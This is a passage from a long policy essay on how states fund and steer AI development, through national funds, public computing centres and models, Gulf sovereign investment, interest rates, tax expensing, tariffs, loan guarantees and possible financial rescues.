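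The National Growth Fund, which started in December 2025, is much larger and has no such contest. It is to provide 150 trillion won (about $100 billion) over five years, half from government-guaranteed bonds and half from private finance, with about 30 trillion for AI. It can lend as well as buy shares. The government wants at least 40 percent of the money spent outside the Seoul area. This may be good regional policy, but it gives the managers a reason to fund a weaker project because of its location.

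Japan has concentrated its investment on one company, Rapidus. Eight Japanese firms, including Toyota and Sony, founded it in 2022 to make 2-nanometre chips, the most advanced now in production, from 2027. The firms contributed 7.3 billion yen, while the government expects its own support to reach about 2.9 trillion yen (close to $19 billion) by March 2028. The government releases the money in yearly instalments after outside experts review progress. Rapidus made working test transistors in July 2025, an important milestone.

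The Japanese government also became a shareholder in Rapidus, with a golden share that lets it veto major decisions. Most of its other shares reportedly carry no votes, but it can convert them into voting shares if the company gets into serious trouble. This design is more careful than that of the US government's Intel stake, because the state gains more control only if the company does badly.

Unlike Korea's contest, Rapidus still leaves Japan with no second team to switch to, and each instalment makes the next more painful to refuse. If the factory works but attracts few customers, ministers will have to decide whether to keep paying, as with the half-finished training run described earlier, and they probably will.

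### What a planner can know

The best-known objection to planning comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people, and much of it is about particular places and moments, so no office can collect it in time. Prices instead convey what people need to know. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and every user saves tin without needing to know why it is scarce.

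China's data centres fit this argument well. In 2023, local officials could see that Beijing wanted computing power, but not what kind customers would need two years later. Demand then shifted from training many small models towards running a few good ones, preferably near the users, and prices fell. MIT Technology Review reported that the monthly rent for a server with eight H100s had dropped from about 180,000 yuan to 75,000. Officials with construction targets had much less reason than private builders to stop building in response.

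Provinces make the waste worse by copying one another, since their officials all read the same plan and compete for the same promotions. If ten cities each build enough data centres to serve a fifth of national demand, each project looks sensible on its own, but together they supply twice what the country needs and half the capacity stands idle. Xi Jinping complained about such duplication in July 2025, asking whether every province really had to develop AI, computing and electric cars.

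Private investors also copy one another, and American technology companies may be overbuilding now. But cities have soft budget constraints, so they can keep an empty data centre going for longer than private investors can.

The strongest reply to Hayek is that some things are easier to plan than others. A power line takes years to build, lasts for decades and is useful whether the data centre it supplies trains models or runs them. Private companies may also wait for one another, since nobody wants to be the first to build either the line or the data centre. State Grid's investment plan, 40 percent larger than the last one, addresses that problem, and if the AI boom fades, the electricity can go to factories and cars. Chips lose much of their value within a few years, so buying the wrong ones is a far more expensive mistake.

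State planning is least suited to model research, because a planner would have to know which methods will work before anyone has tried them. The Chinese developer that most alarmed American investors, for example, came out of a hedge fund rather than any of the programmes in the table. Schaefer makes a related point about chipmaking, where she thinks the state can do little more to speed up research but can still get more from the hardware China already has.

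A state can plan to catch up more easily than it can plan to lead, because it can see what others have built. South Korea could aim for 95 percent of the performance of the best foreign models only because those models already existed. The think tank Bruegel finds that Chinese companies have so far done better in applied technology than at the frontier, which roughly fits the idea that planning works best where others have gone first. That could change, and Chinese models are now close enough to the best American ones that the next few years should be a fair test of whether planning can also produce a lead.

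## Public computing centres, public models and sovereign wealth funds

Governments can also buy computers and let people use them, train a model with public money, or invest in foreign developers through a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund). They can do this without any power over private companies, as long as companies are willing to sell to them.

### Europe's AI factories

The EU has set up 19 AI factories, which are supercomputing centres with staff who help researchers and companies use the machines. Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-Gigafabriken* (2026) also counts 13 smaller offices that support small companies free of charge.

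JUPITER, the largest of the supercomputers, is in Germany and has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. Their combined computing power is roughly 2 percent of what Epoch AI estimated for Anthropic at the end of 2025. JUPITER cost about €500 million, including several years of operation. EuroHPC JU, the body through which the EU and its member states buy supercomputers, paid half and owns the machine. The German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia paid the rest.

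Users apply for time on these machines instead of renting it. Scientists, public bodies and companies anywhere in Europe can apply, wherever the computer is (EuroHPC JU, 2024). A start-up can get up to 50,000 chip-hours free through a fast procedure. That is enough to adapt an existing model, but only about 1 percent of what Switzerland needed to train its public model, Apertus.

### How the gigafactories are financed

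In February 2025 the European Commission announced much larger centres, called AI gigafactories, and in July 2026 invited bids for up to seven. Private consortia will build and operate them, and EuroHPC JU and participating states will buy computing time, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The EU will pass its share of that time to European start-ups (Open Future's *Council Regulation amending the EuroHPC Regulation*, 2026).

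The Commission hopes that up to €10 billion of public money will attract at least €20 billion from private investors. But the public share of any one project is smaller than the public share of those totals. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU will buy computing time worth at most 17 percent of the cost of the computing equipment, and that member states must contribute at least as much as the EU.

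Suppose a gigafactory costs €5 billion, of which €3 billion goes on computing equipment. The EU would buy up to €510 million of computing time, and member states could buy the same amount. Together they would cover at most 34 percent of the equipment cost, but only about 20 percent of the project cost. They would pay only once the centre was running, so the consortium would have to finance the construction itself.

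The tender has one lot for medium-sized centres and one for large ones. The amounts come from The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* and the chip requirements from ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. The final row assumes that Europe's most powerful AI factory is the one with JUPITER.

| | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|
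| Maximum number | 4 | 3 |
| EU money per site, phase one | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per site, phase two | €400 million | €800 million |
| Chips in phase one, compared with Europe's most powerful AI factory | Same number | Twice as many |
| Chips in phase two | Three times as many | Four times as many |
| Approximate chips per site in phase two | 72,000 | 96,000 |

All seven sites together would have about 576,000 chips, just under half of Epoch's estimate for Anthropic in 2025. However, Epoch counts in H100s, and the new chips would be faster.

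Only the EU's €1 billion for phase one is certain. The other €4 billion depends on the EU budget after 2027, which governments have not agreed.

### Why no gigafactory exists yet

The Commission had expected four or five initial proposals in 2025 and received 77. But no bids had arrived by October 2026, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026), and EuroHPC JU moved the November deadline to December 3 for large sites and February 4, 2027 for medium ones. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, called the delay "very regrettable" and said member states had asked for more time to arrange money and contracts (ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA*, 2026).

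Several groups are preparing bids. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* lists the Spanish government, Catalonia, Telefónica and Banco Santander among the members of one consortium. Deutsche Telekom is considering a bid but has doubts about the economics, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*. If the Commission picks the winners in early 2027, the first centres could open in the second half of 2028.

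The main doubt is whether there will be enough customers. Industry experts told the news site Reporter that very few companies want to rent computing power to train their own models, according to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*. They also objected to a requirement to split capacity equally between training and running models, because they estimate that about 30 percent of current demand is for training and 70 percent is for running models.

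The tender lets hyperscalers be anchor customers, the large early buyers that make a project viable. Open Future points out that Europe created the gigafactories to depend less on these companies, and that the services hyperscalers run there may fall outside the sovereignty conditions. This is a serious weakness, but an American company that rents space in a European-run facility is still easier to replace than one that runs the facility itself. When the contract ended, the consortium could give the space to a European customer, if one wanted it by then.

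### India's subsidy for chip users

India subsidises the rental of computing power from private companies. The government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of about 104 billion rupees ($1.2 billion), not all of it for computing. Cloud companies bid to supply chips at an hourly price. Start-ups, universities and public bodies apply to use them, and the government covers up to 40 percent of the bill. By late 2025 the mission had arranged access to about 38,000 chips, and users paid an average of about 65 rupees an hour, or roughly 70 US cents. In February 2026 the technology minister promised another 20,000 chips.

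India's average price of 65 rupees an hour after a 40 percent subsidy implies an unsubsidized price of about 108 rupees, or $1.20. An H100 often rents for about $2.50 an hour elsewhere, so the bidding may have lowered the price more than the subsidy did, although the Indian average includes some weaker chips.

Under this arrangement, the cloud companies own the chips and bear the loss if the chips become outdated. As with China's compute vouchers, the state pays nothing for unused chips. But India will own no computers when the subsidy ends. The mission has also given a few developers much larger allocations, which led to discussion of a possible state shareholding in Sarvam AI.

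### Apertus, ALIA and SEA-LION

Some governments have also built AI models. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already operate public AI laboratories, as Schneier and Sanders (2026) point out in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*.

Training a model takes roughly six calculations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. The table uses that rule to compare the three public models with one of Meta's. It estimates the cost of the final training run by assuming that H100 chips run at 40 percent of their top speed and cost $2.50 an hour each.

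| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Calculations | Chip rental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Switzerland, 2025) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | $11 million |
| ALIA-40B (Spain, 2025) | 40 billion | 9.4 trillion | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | $4 million |
| SEA-LION 7B (Singapore, 2023) | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 4 × 10²² | under $0.1 million |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta, 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | $67 million |

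The final training run is usually a small part of a model's total cost. Singapore's government gave the programme behind SEA-LION S$70 million (about US$52 million), mostly for people, data and later versions.

Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre built Apertus and published its training data and methods as well as its weights. The team compared Apertus's performance with that of Llama 3, which Meta had released about sixteen months earlier and was not the best model even then. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations for Grok 4, which came out two months before Apertus. That is about 80 times as many as Apertus took.

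The Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained ALIA on text in 35 European languages, with extra weight on Spanish, Catalan, Basque and Galician. The center first published only a base model, which continues a text but was not trained to answer questions. Other developers could build on it, but it was of little use to an ordinary office. Training the model took about a seventeenth of the computing that Meta had used for Llama 3.1 the year before.

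The government programme AI Singapore trained the early versions of SEA-LION from scratch, then began adapting open models from Meta, Google and later Alibaba to South-East Asian languages. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) notes claims that SEA-LION does better than leading companies' models in Indonesian languages. Adapting a model is probably the cheapest way for a small country to get a good one, because someone else has paid for most of the training. But Singapore needs foreign companies to keep publishing their models. South Korea's judges disqualified Naver for a similar use of foreign technology.

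### The case for a public option

A public option is a state service that people can use or ignore, like a public library. Franklin Roosevelt defended the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity company founded in 1933, partly by arguing that its prices would show what private utilities ought to charge. A public AI service could provide a similar benchmark for AI prices. It could also serve researchers and speakers of small languages, whom private companies have little reason to pursue as customers. Schneier and Sanders add that a public developer could refuse advertising, use only properly licensed training data, and answer to elected representatives.

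Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal argue in *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024) that a government that builds some of its own AI also trains its own experts and depends less on a few contractors. Those experts could help regulators understand what private developers tell them, a benefit that a small shareholding would not provide.

Public provision also avoids some of the dangers of licences and vetoes. Officials who run a public model cannot use it to punish a private developer, and a company that dislikes the model can ignore it. But officials can influence the public model's answers. Yew and colleagues report that South Korea's push for its own models was partly a response to GPT-4 describing the ownership of the Dokdo islands as disputed between Japan and South Korea. The South Korean government considers the islands indisputably Korean. A model whose answers matched the government's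 position would be no more reliable on the subject.

Critics object that a public option soon falls behind and, as Stan (2026) points out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, buys the same foreign chips as everyone else. The Commission has signed letters of intent with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to supply the gigafactories, and it would take many years to end this reliance on American chips. Still, if Washington stopped new sales, the chips a European consortium already had would keep working for a few years, while customers of Fable 5 lost the model overnight.

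Critics are right that the public models built so far have fallen behind, but how much this matters depends on the use. A hospital summarising notes in Catalan may not need the best model in the world, but a software company choosing a coding assistant probably does, so Apertus puts no pressure on the price of Claude. Chinese and other open models already put more pressure on that price than any public laboratory has.

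The case for public computing centres seems stronger than the case for training a general model from scratch. People can use a computing centre for whatever turns out to be needed, including drug research and safety tests that no company would pay for. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) records that publicly granted supercomputer time has also supported outside projects, such as the open model that BigScience published in 2022. A public model makes most sense where it offers something that private ones lack, such as training data that anyone can inspect.

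### What MGX and Humain own

The Gulf states have plenty of money but relatively few AI researchers, and they have mostly invested in foreign AI companies. Abu Dhabi founded MGX in 2024 through Mubadala, an older state fund, and the AI company G42. MGX's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the emirate's deputy ruler. MGX owns shares in OpenAI and has invested in Anthropic and in xAI, which SpaceX bought in 2026. According to WAM's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s second board meeting of 2026* (2026), MGX helped lead OpenAI's $122 billion round in March 2026. It had already added to its original investment four times.

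MGX invested in OpenAI again in November. OpenAI raised an initial $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and the Japanese company SoftBank also took part, according to CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*. Nobody has published the size of MGX's contribution, but even the whole $11 billion would have bought only about 0.9 percent of the company. SoftBank has invested $64.6 billion over several years and owns about 13 percent, according to Arab48's *بمشاركة "سوفت بنك" و"إم جي إكس* (2026).

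The terms of MGX's shares in OpenAI are private, and it may have negotiated rights to information, as large investors often do. But like OpenAI's other investors, it cannot replace the directors. MGX was also one of the four initial funders of Stargate, the $500 billion plan for American data centres, but SoftBank took responsibility for the finances and OpenAI for operations.

Saudi Arabia's Humain both invests and builds. The kingdom's sovereign wealth fund created it in 2025 and still owns 51 percent. The state oil company Aramco has held the other 49 percent since November 1, 2026, according to *Saudi Aramco Buys $2.6B Stake in HUMAIN* (Blake, 2026).

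Humain invested $3 billion in xAI shortly before SpaceX bought the company, and called itself a "significant minority shareholder", according to Verdict's *HUMAIN takes minority stake in xAI with $3bn investment*. After the takeover it held 0.24 percent of SpaceX, according to Haqqin.az's *Саудовцы вложат миллиарды в стартап Маска*. Elon Musk controls most of SpaceX's votes, so Humain's shares carry almost no influence.

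Humain got more from its contracts with xAI than from its shares in the company. In November 2025 the two companies agreed to jointly develop more than 500 megawatts of data centres and to use xAI's Grok models in Saudi Arabia. Abu Dhabi has a comparable arrangement with OpenAI, which will supply models to the emirate's state oil company, ADNOC, and run them on computers in the Emirates (Habertürk's *OpenAI'ın değeri 1,25 trilyon dolar oldu*). A host country has some practical control over a data centre on its land because it supplies the electricity and can enforce its laws there.

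### American licences and Gulf money

The Gulf data centres need American chips, and the US government decides how many they get. US officials cleared sales of advanced chips to Saudi Arabia in November 2025, the same month Humain made its data centre deal with xAI, according to TAG24's *Elon Musk's xAI scores massive investment from Saudi Arabia's Humain*. The Commerce Department let Humain and G42 each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements.

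Humain later announced 84 megawatts of new capacity with Nvidia. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) equates this to about 27,000 chips, or 3.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, the 35,000 chips approved in 2025 would need about 110 megawatts, less than 4 percent of the 3 gigawatts Humain wants by 2030. The company will therefore have to keep the US government's goodwill for years.

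The United States has also asked for money and exclusivity. In 2024 G42 removed Chinese equipment from its systems to reassure Washington, and Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in it and took a seat on its board. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it builds at home. Press reports on the draft agreement said American companies would operate about four-fifths of the chips going to the Emirates.

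Humain also depends on its customers. Of its 84 new megawatts, 50 are for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Humain is also seeking outside investors and preparing to sell shares to the public while the kingdom restrains its spending. Hancock (2026), in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*, warns that the company may struggle to find enough customers.

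The developers depend on Gulf money too, though less than the Gulf projects depend on American chips, because OpenAI has many possible investors and the Gulf has almost no other source of comparable chips. OpenAI had hoped to raise up to $30 billion in the November round and had raised $15 billion by November 12, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. It had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, so $15 billion would cover about four months at that rate. A state fund willing to keep investing becomes more valuable when other investors hesitate.

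Yew and colleagues compare today's sales of "sovereign AI" with the concessions under which American and British companies controlled Middle Eastern oil. They admit the comparison is imperfect, since the oil companies came for a resource the host already had, while AI companies bring theirs with them. This makes the Gulf's position weaker now. Saudi Arabia could gradually buy out Aramco's American owners in the 1970s because the oil stayed in the ground whoever ran the company. If Nvidia stopped selling to Humain, the data centres would be out of date within a few years.

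### What one billion dollars buys

| $1 billion spent on | What the state gets |
|---|---|
| Chips alone | About 18,000 to 27,000 recent Nvidia chips |
| A complete data centre | 20 to 29 megawatts, with about 6,500 to 9,000 chips |
| An Indian-style rent subsidy | About 2 billion chip-hours, enough for 38,000 chips for six years |
| OpenAI shares at the November price | 0.08 percent of the company |

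These figures are rough. The higher chip count is based on a loan that Saudi Arabia's infrastructure fund gave Humain in November 2026. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) reports up to $293 million for chips using about 25 megawatts, which works out at about $36,500 a chip, though the loan may not cover the whole price. The lower count assumes that a rack of 72 chips costs $4 million, or about $55,600 a chip. Industry estimates for a complete data centre range from about $35 billion to $50 billion a gigawatt.

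A state that spent its billion on a data centre with 8,000 chips, each about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, could perform about 6 × 10²⁵ calculations in 90 days. That is ten times as many as it took to train Apertus, but about an eighth of Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. The chips would lose most of their value within about five years.

The OpenAI shares might rise or fall by far more than that, and they would give the state no computing power. They suit a government that wants a share of the profits and can afford to lose the money, but they would not make it less dependent on foreign suppliers, and a foreign government could freeze them. The $3 billion that Humain invested in xAI would have paid for 60 to 86 megawatts at these prices, about as much as its whole expansion with Nvidia.

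## Interest rates, credit, taxes and guarantees

Governments and central banks also affect AI investment through interest rates and taxes, most of which apply to every company. These change the cost of owning chips and power plants, and so the number that companies buy, but owners can usually still decide how to use them.

### The yearly cost of a chip and a power plant

The user cost of capital is what it costs to own an asset for a year, including the return the owner could have earned by putting the money elsewhere. The economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson popularised a formula for it in 1967, usually written as:

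*c = p(r + d)(1 − tz)/(1 − t)*

Here *p* is the asset's price, *r* is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), *d* is the share of its value that the asset loses each year, and *t* is the tax rate on profits. *z* is today's value of the depreciation deductions a company can claim for each dollar it spends. Later deductions are worth less today, so *z* is normally below 1.

Under full expensing, a company deducts the whole price at once, so *z* is 1. The two tax terms then cancel, leaving *c = p(r + d)*. At a real interest rate of 5 percent, a chip that loses 25 percent of its value a year costs 30 cents a year for each dollar of its price. If the rate rises to 7 percent, the chip costs 32 cents, about 7 percent more. The same increase raises the annual cost of a power plant that loses 3 percent of its value a year from 8 cents to 10, or 25 percent.

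The table compares this change with the measures discussed below. The row on slow deductions assumes a 21 percent tax, 2 percent inflation, and equal yearly deductions over 5 years for the chip and 20 for the plant.

| Yearly cost per dollar of price | Chip | Power plant |
|---|---|---|
| Full expensing, 5 percent interest | 30 cents | 8 cents |
| Interest at 7 percent | 32 cents | 10 cents |
| Slow deductions instead of full expensing | 31 cents | 8.9 cents |
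| Guarantee that cuts interest to 3 percent | 28 cents | 6 cents |
| 25 percent tariff on chips | 37.5 cents | 8 cents |
| 35 percent tax credit | 19.5 cents | 5.2 cents |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows how quickly today's chips will lose their value. But interest is a small part of the cost of anything that wears out in a few years.

A data centre combines both kinds of asset. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), uses the rule of thumb that a quarter of the money goes on the building and three quarters on the equipment. If the building wears out as slowly as the power plant, and tax is ignored, the same rise in rates makes the whole data centre about 8 percent more expensive to own. Higher rates may therefore have more effect on the choice of power source than on the data centre itself.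 They favour gas plants, which are fairly cheap to build but expensive to run, over nuclear plants, which are expensive to build but fairly cheap to run.

Interest rates also affect share prices, an effect the formula leaves out. If investors expect a company's profits to grow 3 percent a year forever and want a 5 percent return, they will pay 50 times next year's profit for it. If they want 7 percent, they will pay only 25 times. A developer that pays for chips by selling shares would then have to give up twice as much of the company to raise the same sum.

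Investors can also become less willing to fund AI developers while interest rates stay the same. OpenAI cut the target for its autumn 2026 funding round by at least a third as investors worried about spending on AI infrastructure, according to Nairametrics (2026).

Interest rates were rising in late 2026. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) reports that major central banks were tightening policy because energy prices had pushed up inflation. Some US policymakers had suggested a half-point rise in December, according to Central Banking's *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble* (2026). Any effect on AI would be a side effect of fighting inflation. A central bank that raised rates to slow AI down would also hurt home buyers and small firms, and it might not slow AI much. BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026) suggests that the hyperscalers are spending partly because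 they expect only a few companies to dominate the market. A company that believes this would keep spending even if its borrowing rate rose by two percentage points.

### How the build-out came to depend on debt

Large technology companies used to fund most of their investment from operating cash flow, but they have quickly come to rely more on debt. Hyperscalers sold more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025, according to BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). In 2026 they sold more than $200 billion in the US market alone, and investment exceeded operating cash flow at most of them, according to Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*. Most of the 2025 bonds run for more than five years, so a rise in rates affects new projects long before it affects those already financed.

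Some of the borrowing does not appear as debt in the hyperscalers' accounts. In a common arrangement, several investors set up a separate company to build or buy a data centre. That company borrows most of the money from private lenders. The hyperscaler takes a minority stake, signs a long lease, and sometimes guarantees part of the building's future value. The company pays the interest from the hyperscaler's rent. The BIS calls this shadow borrowing, because the hyperscaler has taken on an obligation much like debt.

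*The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how the US Federal Reserve tried in November to count these promises. Seven companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, had signed more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet begun and made more than $2 trillion of other commitments, such as contracts to pay for something whether or not they use it. The European Central Bank (ECB) puts such obligations at more than $4 trillion, though it may not be counting the same things. The Fed warns against comparing its total directly with debt. A ten-year lease at $1 billion a year, for example, counts as $10 billion, although the rent is paid over the ten years.

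Private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies, have become important lenders too. Aldasoro and colleagues found that their outstanding loans to AI-related companies had grown from almost nothing to more than $200 billion, nearly 8 percent of all private credit. The funds charged these companies an average of 6.2 percentage points above a benchmark rate, compared with 6.1 for other borrowers. The researchers see a conflict between lenders, who treat AI companies as ordinary risks, and shareholders, who expect extraordinary profits. The two views may be compatible, because a lender gets only its interest however well the company does, so a company with a small chance of enormous profits can be both valuable and risky to lend to.

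The largest US bank groups have close to $1 trillion of exposure to big technology companies, data centre developers, private credit funds and utilities, according to Lichtenberg. That figure includes a lot of lending that has little to do with AI. Life insurers and high-yield bond funds hold some of the riskier debt. The ECB thinks a fall in AI assets would do little direct harm to European banks but could hurt them through the investment funds and other lenders they deal with.

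Chips are also poor security for a long loan. A chip that loses 25 percent of its value a year is worth about 32 percent of its original price after four years, when the borrower may still owe most of the loan.

A government could use its authority over lenders to slow the build-out of computing power. In March 1980 President Carter authorised the Federal Reserve to restrain particular kinds of credit. Consumer borrowing fell so sharply that the Fed removed the controls within months.

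A milder measure would make banks fund more of each data centre loan with their shareholders' money. If the required share rose from 8 to 12 percent, and shareholders' money cost seven percentage points more than borrowed money, the loan would cost the bank about 0.3 percentage points more. That is too little to stop many projects, and borrowers could go to private credit funds instead. Boris Vujčić, the ECB's vice-president, says regulators still have limited tools for dealing with risks outside the banks, according to Realtid's *ECB varnar*.

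### Immediate expensing

A US tax law of July 2025 made full expensing permanent for most business equipment, including chips and servers. Data centre buildings generally do not qualify, so companies deduct their cost over 39 years.

The Treasury bears the cost, though it recovers much of the tax later. A company that spends $100 on chips pays $21 less tax now but has no deductions left on those chips for later years. In effect the government puts up 21 percent of the money and collects 21 percent of the later profits, like a shareholder with no votes. The benefit goes mainly to companies with profits to tax. OpenAI loses money and would have to save its deductions for later, while Microsoft can use its own at once. OpenAI may still gain if its landlords pass their savings on in lower rents.

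In the example, expensing makes chips only about 3 percent cheaper to own, which means many companies would have bought the same chips without it. It also applies equally to chips used to train a dangerous model and chips used to recommend films.

US states' tax breaks probably affect where data centres are built more than how many are built. Virginia exempts qualifying data centre equipment from sales tax, which cost it $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year, according to the state legislature's audit commission. The state requires companies to promise investment and jobs in return, but it has not required safety tests.

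### Tariffs on chips

A 25 percent tariff that the buyer pays in full raises a chip's yearly cost from 30 cents to 37.5 cents. Interest rates would have to rise from 5 percent to 12.5 percent to raise the cost by as much.

The buyer may not pay all of a tariff on chips. Nvidia has high profit margins and could cut its prices, but it has little reason to while customers are short of chips. Importers might absorb some of the cost. BIS estimates that the American companies most affected by the general US tariffs of 2025 absorbed about two thirds of the extra cost in lower profits and passed a third on to consumers. A developer that is already losing money has no profits to cut, so it would have to charge users more or buy fewer chips.

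The US government has so far spared its own AI industry this cost. Its January 2026 tariff applies to certain advanced chips, including H200s bound for China, but exempts those for American data centres. A tariff without that exemption would also give developers a reason to build abroad, where they could buy the same chips without paying it.

Exemptions give officials some influence over companies. Under a trade agreement that the United States and Taiwan announced the same month, a Taiwanese company building a chip factory in America can import up to two and a half times the factory's planned capacity free of these duties. The threat of the tariff helps get factories built. A president could in principle offer a developer a similar exemption in return for access to its models, but that would be hard to justify under a law meant to protect the domestic chip supply.

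### Loan guarantees and the backstop dispute

A guarantee is a promise to repay a lender if the borrower cannot. Suppose a company borrows $1 billion to build a power plant, and a federal guarantee cuts the interest rate by two percentage points. The company saves $20 million in the first year. If the company has a 10 percent chance of defaulting, and the lenders would recover 40 percent of the money, the expected loss to taxpayers is $60 million. US law has required agencies to include such estimates in the budget since the early 1990s, but estimates for a new industry can easily be wrong.

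The government also lends money directly. In November 2025 the Energy Department agreed to lend the power company Constellation $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Microsoft, which develops AI, has agreed to buy the electricity for 20 years. It therefore gets much of the benefit of the loan, although the public carries the risk.

That month OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a conference that a government "backstop" could make it cheaper to finance chips and allow companies to borrow more against them. After an outcry, she wrote that she had chosen the wrong word and that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure. Sam Altman said the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, but that it had discussed guarantees for chip factories in the United States.

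David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout. He argued that the country had at least five leading developers and that if one failed, others would take its place.

Critics then found a letter that OpenAI had sent to the White House a few days before Friar spoke. In it, OpenAI asked the government to extend the tax credit for chip factories, now 35 percent, to AI data centres and electrical equipment. OpenAI also favoured grants, loans and guarantees for manufacturers. Most people argued about the guarantee, but the tax credit could have been worth far more. If the credit had covered the chips in a data centre, it would have cut their yearly cost by 35 percent, compared with 7 percent for the guarantee in the table. Taxpayers would also have paid for the credit whether or not the project succeeded.

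As with state planning, the case for guarantees is stronger for power lines and factories than for chips. Chip owners would also keep the profits if AI did well. A guarantee creates a soft budget constraint, because lenders who expect the state to pay have less reason to check whether a project makes sense.

Sacks's argument works if one badly run developer fails, but less well if demand for AI is lower than expected everywhere. Many suppliers own shares in developers that, as BIS points out, have promised to buy from them. If demand were weak everywhere, the companies that should take a failed developer's place would be losing money at the same time. *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system in latest Fed* (Schroeder, 2026) reports that the Fed also considers a more hopeful possibility, that these links would let the largest companies absorb the losses before they reached the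 rest of the financial system.

A government can influence developers by attaching conditions to loan guarantees. An agency could refuse to guarantee a loan for a data centre unless its tenants protected model files and let officials test their models. Developers that need cheap credit would probably accept, but the richest companies could borrow without the guarantee and avoid the conditions.

### Taxes on computing and AI output

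Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested in May 2025 that governments might take about 3 percent of the revenue from AI models and redistribute it. OpenAI's revenue was about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine, so it would have owed about $300 million. Customers would have paid this if OpenAI could raise its prices to cover it; otherwise, its operating loss would have grown by about 3 percent.

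A tax on each token is harder to design. A tax of ten cents per million tokens would add 1 percent to the price of a model that costs $10 per million, but 50 percent to the price of one that costs 20 cents. It would therefore fall most heavily on small, cheap models, which are probably the least dangerous. A tax on a percentage of revenue would avoid this problem. Neither tax would apply to a model that a developer uses only internally.

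Governments could instead tax computing itself, by the chip or by the hour. This would cover computing that developers use internally and give them a reason to look for more efficient methods. But a data centre can move to another country more easily than its customers can. Sales taxes are usually charged where the customer is, so a tax on sales of AI output could cover a foreign developer with domestic users.

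Many economists would also object to taxing computing because companies use it to make other things. A drug company that pays more for computing may do less research, for instance. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed in 1971 that, under certain conditions, a government does better to tax what consumers buy instead. Their result does not apply when the taxed activity harms other people. In that case the tax should match the harm, but computing is a poor measure of the harm an AI model might do. A 10 percent tax would raise the price of renting an H100 from $2.50 an hour to $2.75 whether a company was designing medicines or training a model to break into computers.

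These taxes could raise money for people who lose their jobs, and a high enough tax would slow the whole industry, but they are a weak way to make developers more careful. A government could set a lower rate for models that pass an independent safety test, but it would need most of a licensing system to decide which models qualified.

### How a rescue could lead to ownership

A government can end up owning an AI company without planning to. If revenue from AI grows more slowly than developers promised, a developer might stop paying rent on a data centre. The data centre's owner could then be unable to repay its lenders, and insurers and investment funds would lose money. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, warned in November that a reversal in AI investment could force heavily indebted investors to sell other assets quickly, according to Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US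 Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026). Officials who had ruled out a bailout would then have to decide whether to let the losses spread.

Voters might also demand action. Aldasoro and colleagues found that economic growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average after earlier investment booms ended. American households now hold more of their wealth in shares than during the dot-com boom. Realtid reports that companies were on course to raise about $212 billion in US stock market listings in 2026, up from about $44 billion in 2025. It also reports that the ECB worries about small savers taking on risks they do not understand.

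The rescues of 2008 and 2009 show how quickly a government can gain control over companies by giving them emergency money. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve lent the insurer AIG $85 billion. The government received a claim to 79.9 percent of the company and replaced its chief executive. A month later the Treasury told the heads of nine large financial companies, some of whom did not want the money, to accept $125 billion in return for preferred shares. The shares carried almost no votes, but the money came with limits on dividends and executive pay. Congress tightened the pay limits in February 2009, after the companies had taken the money.

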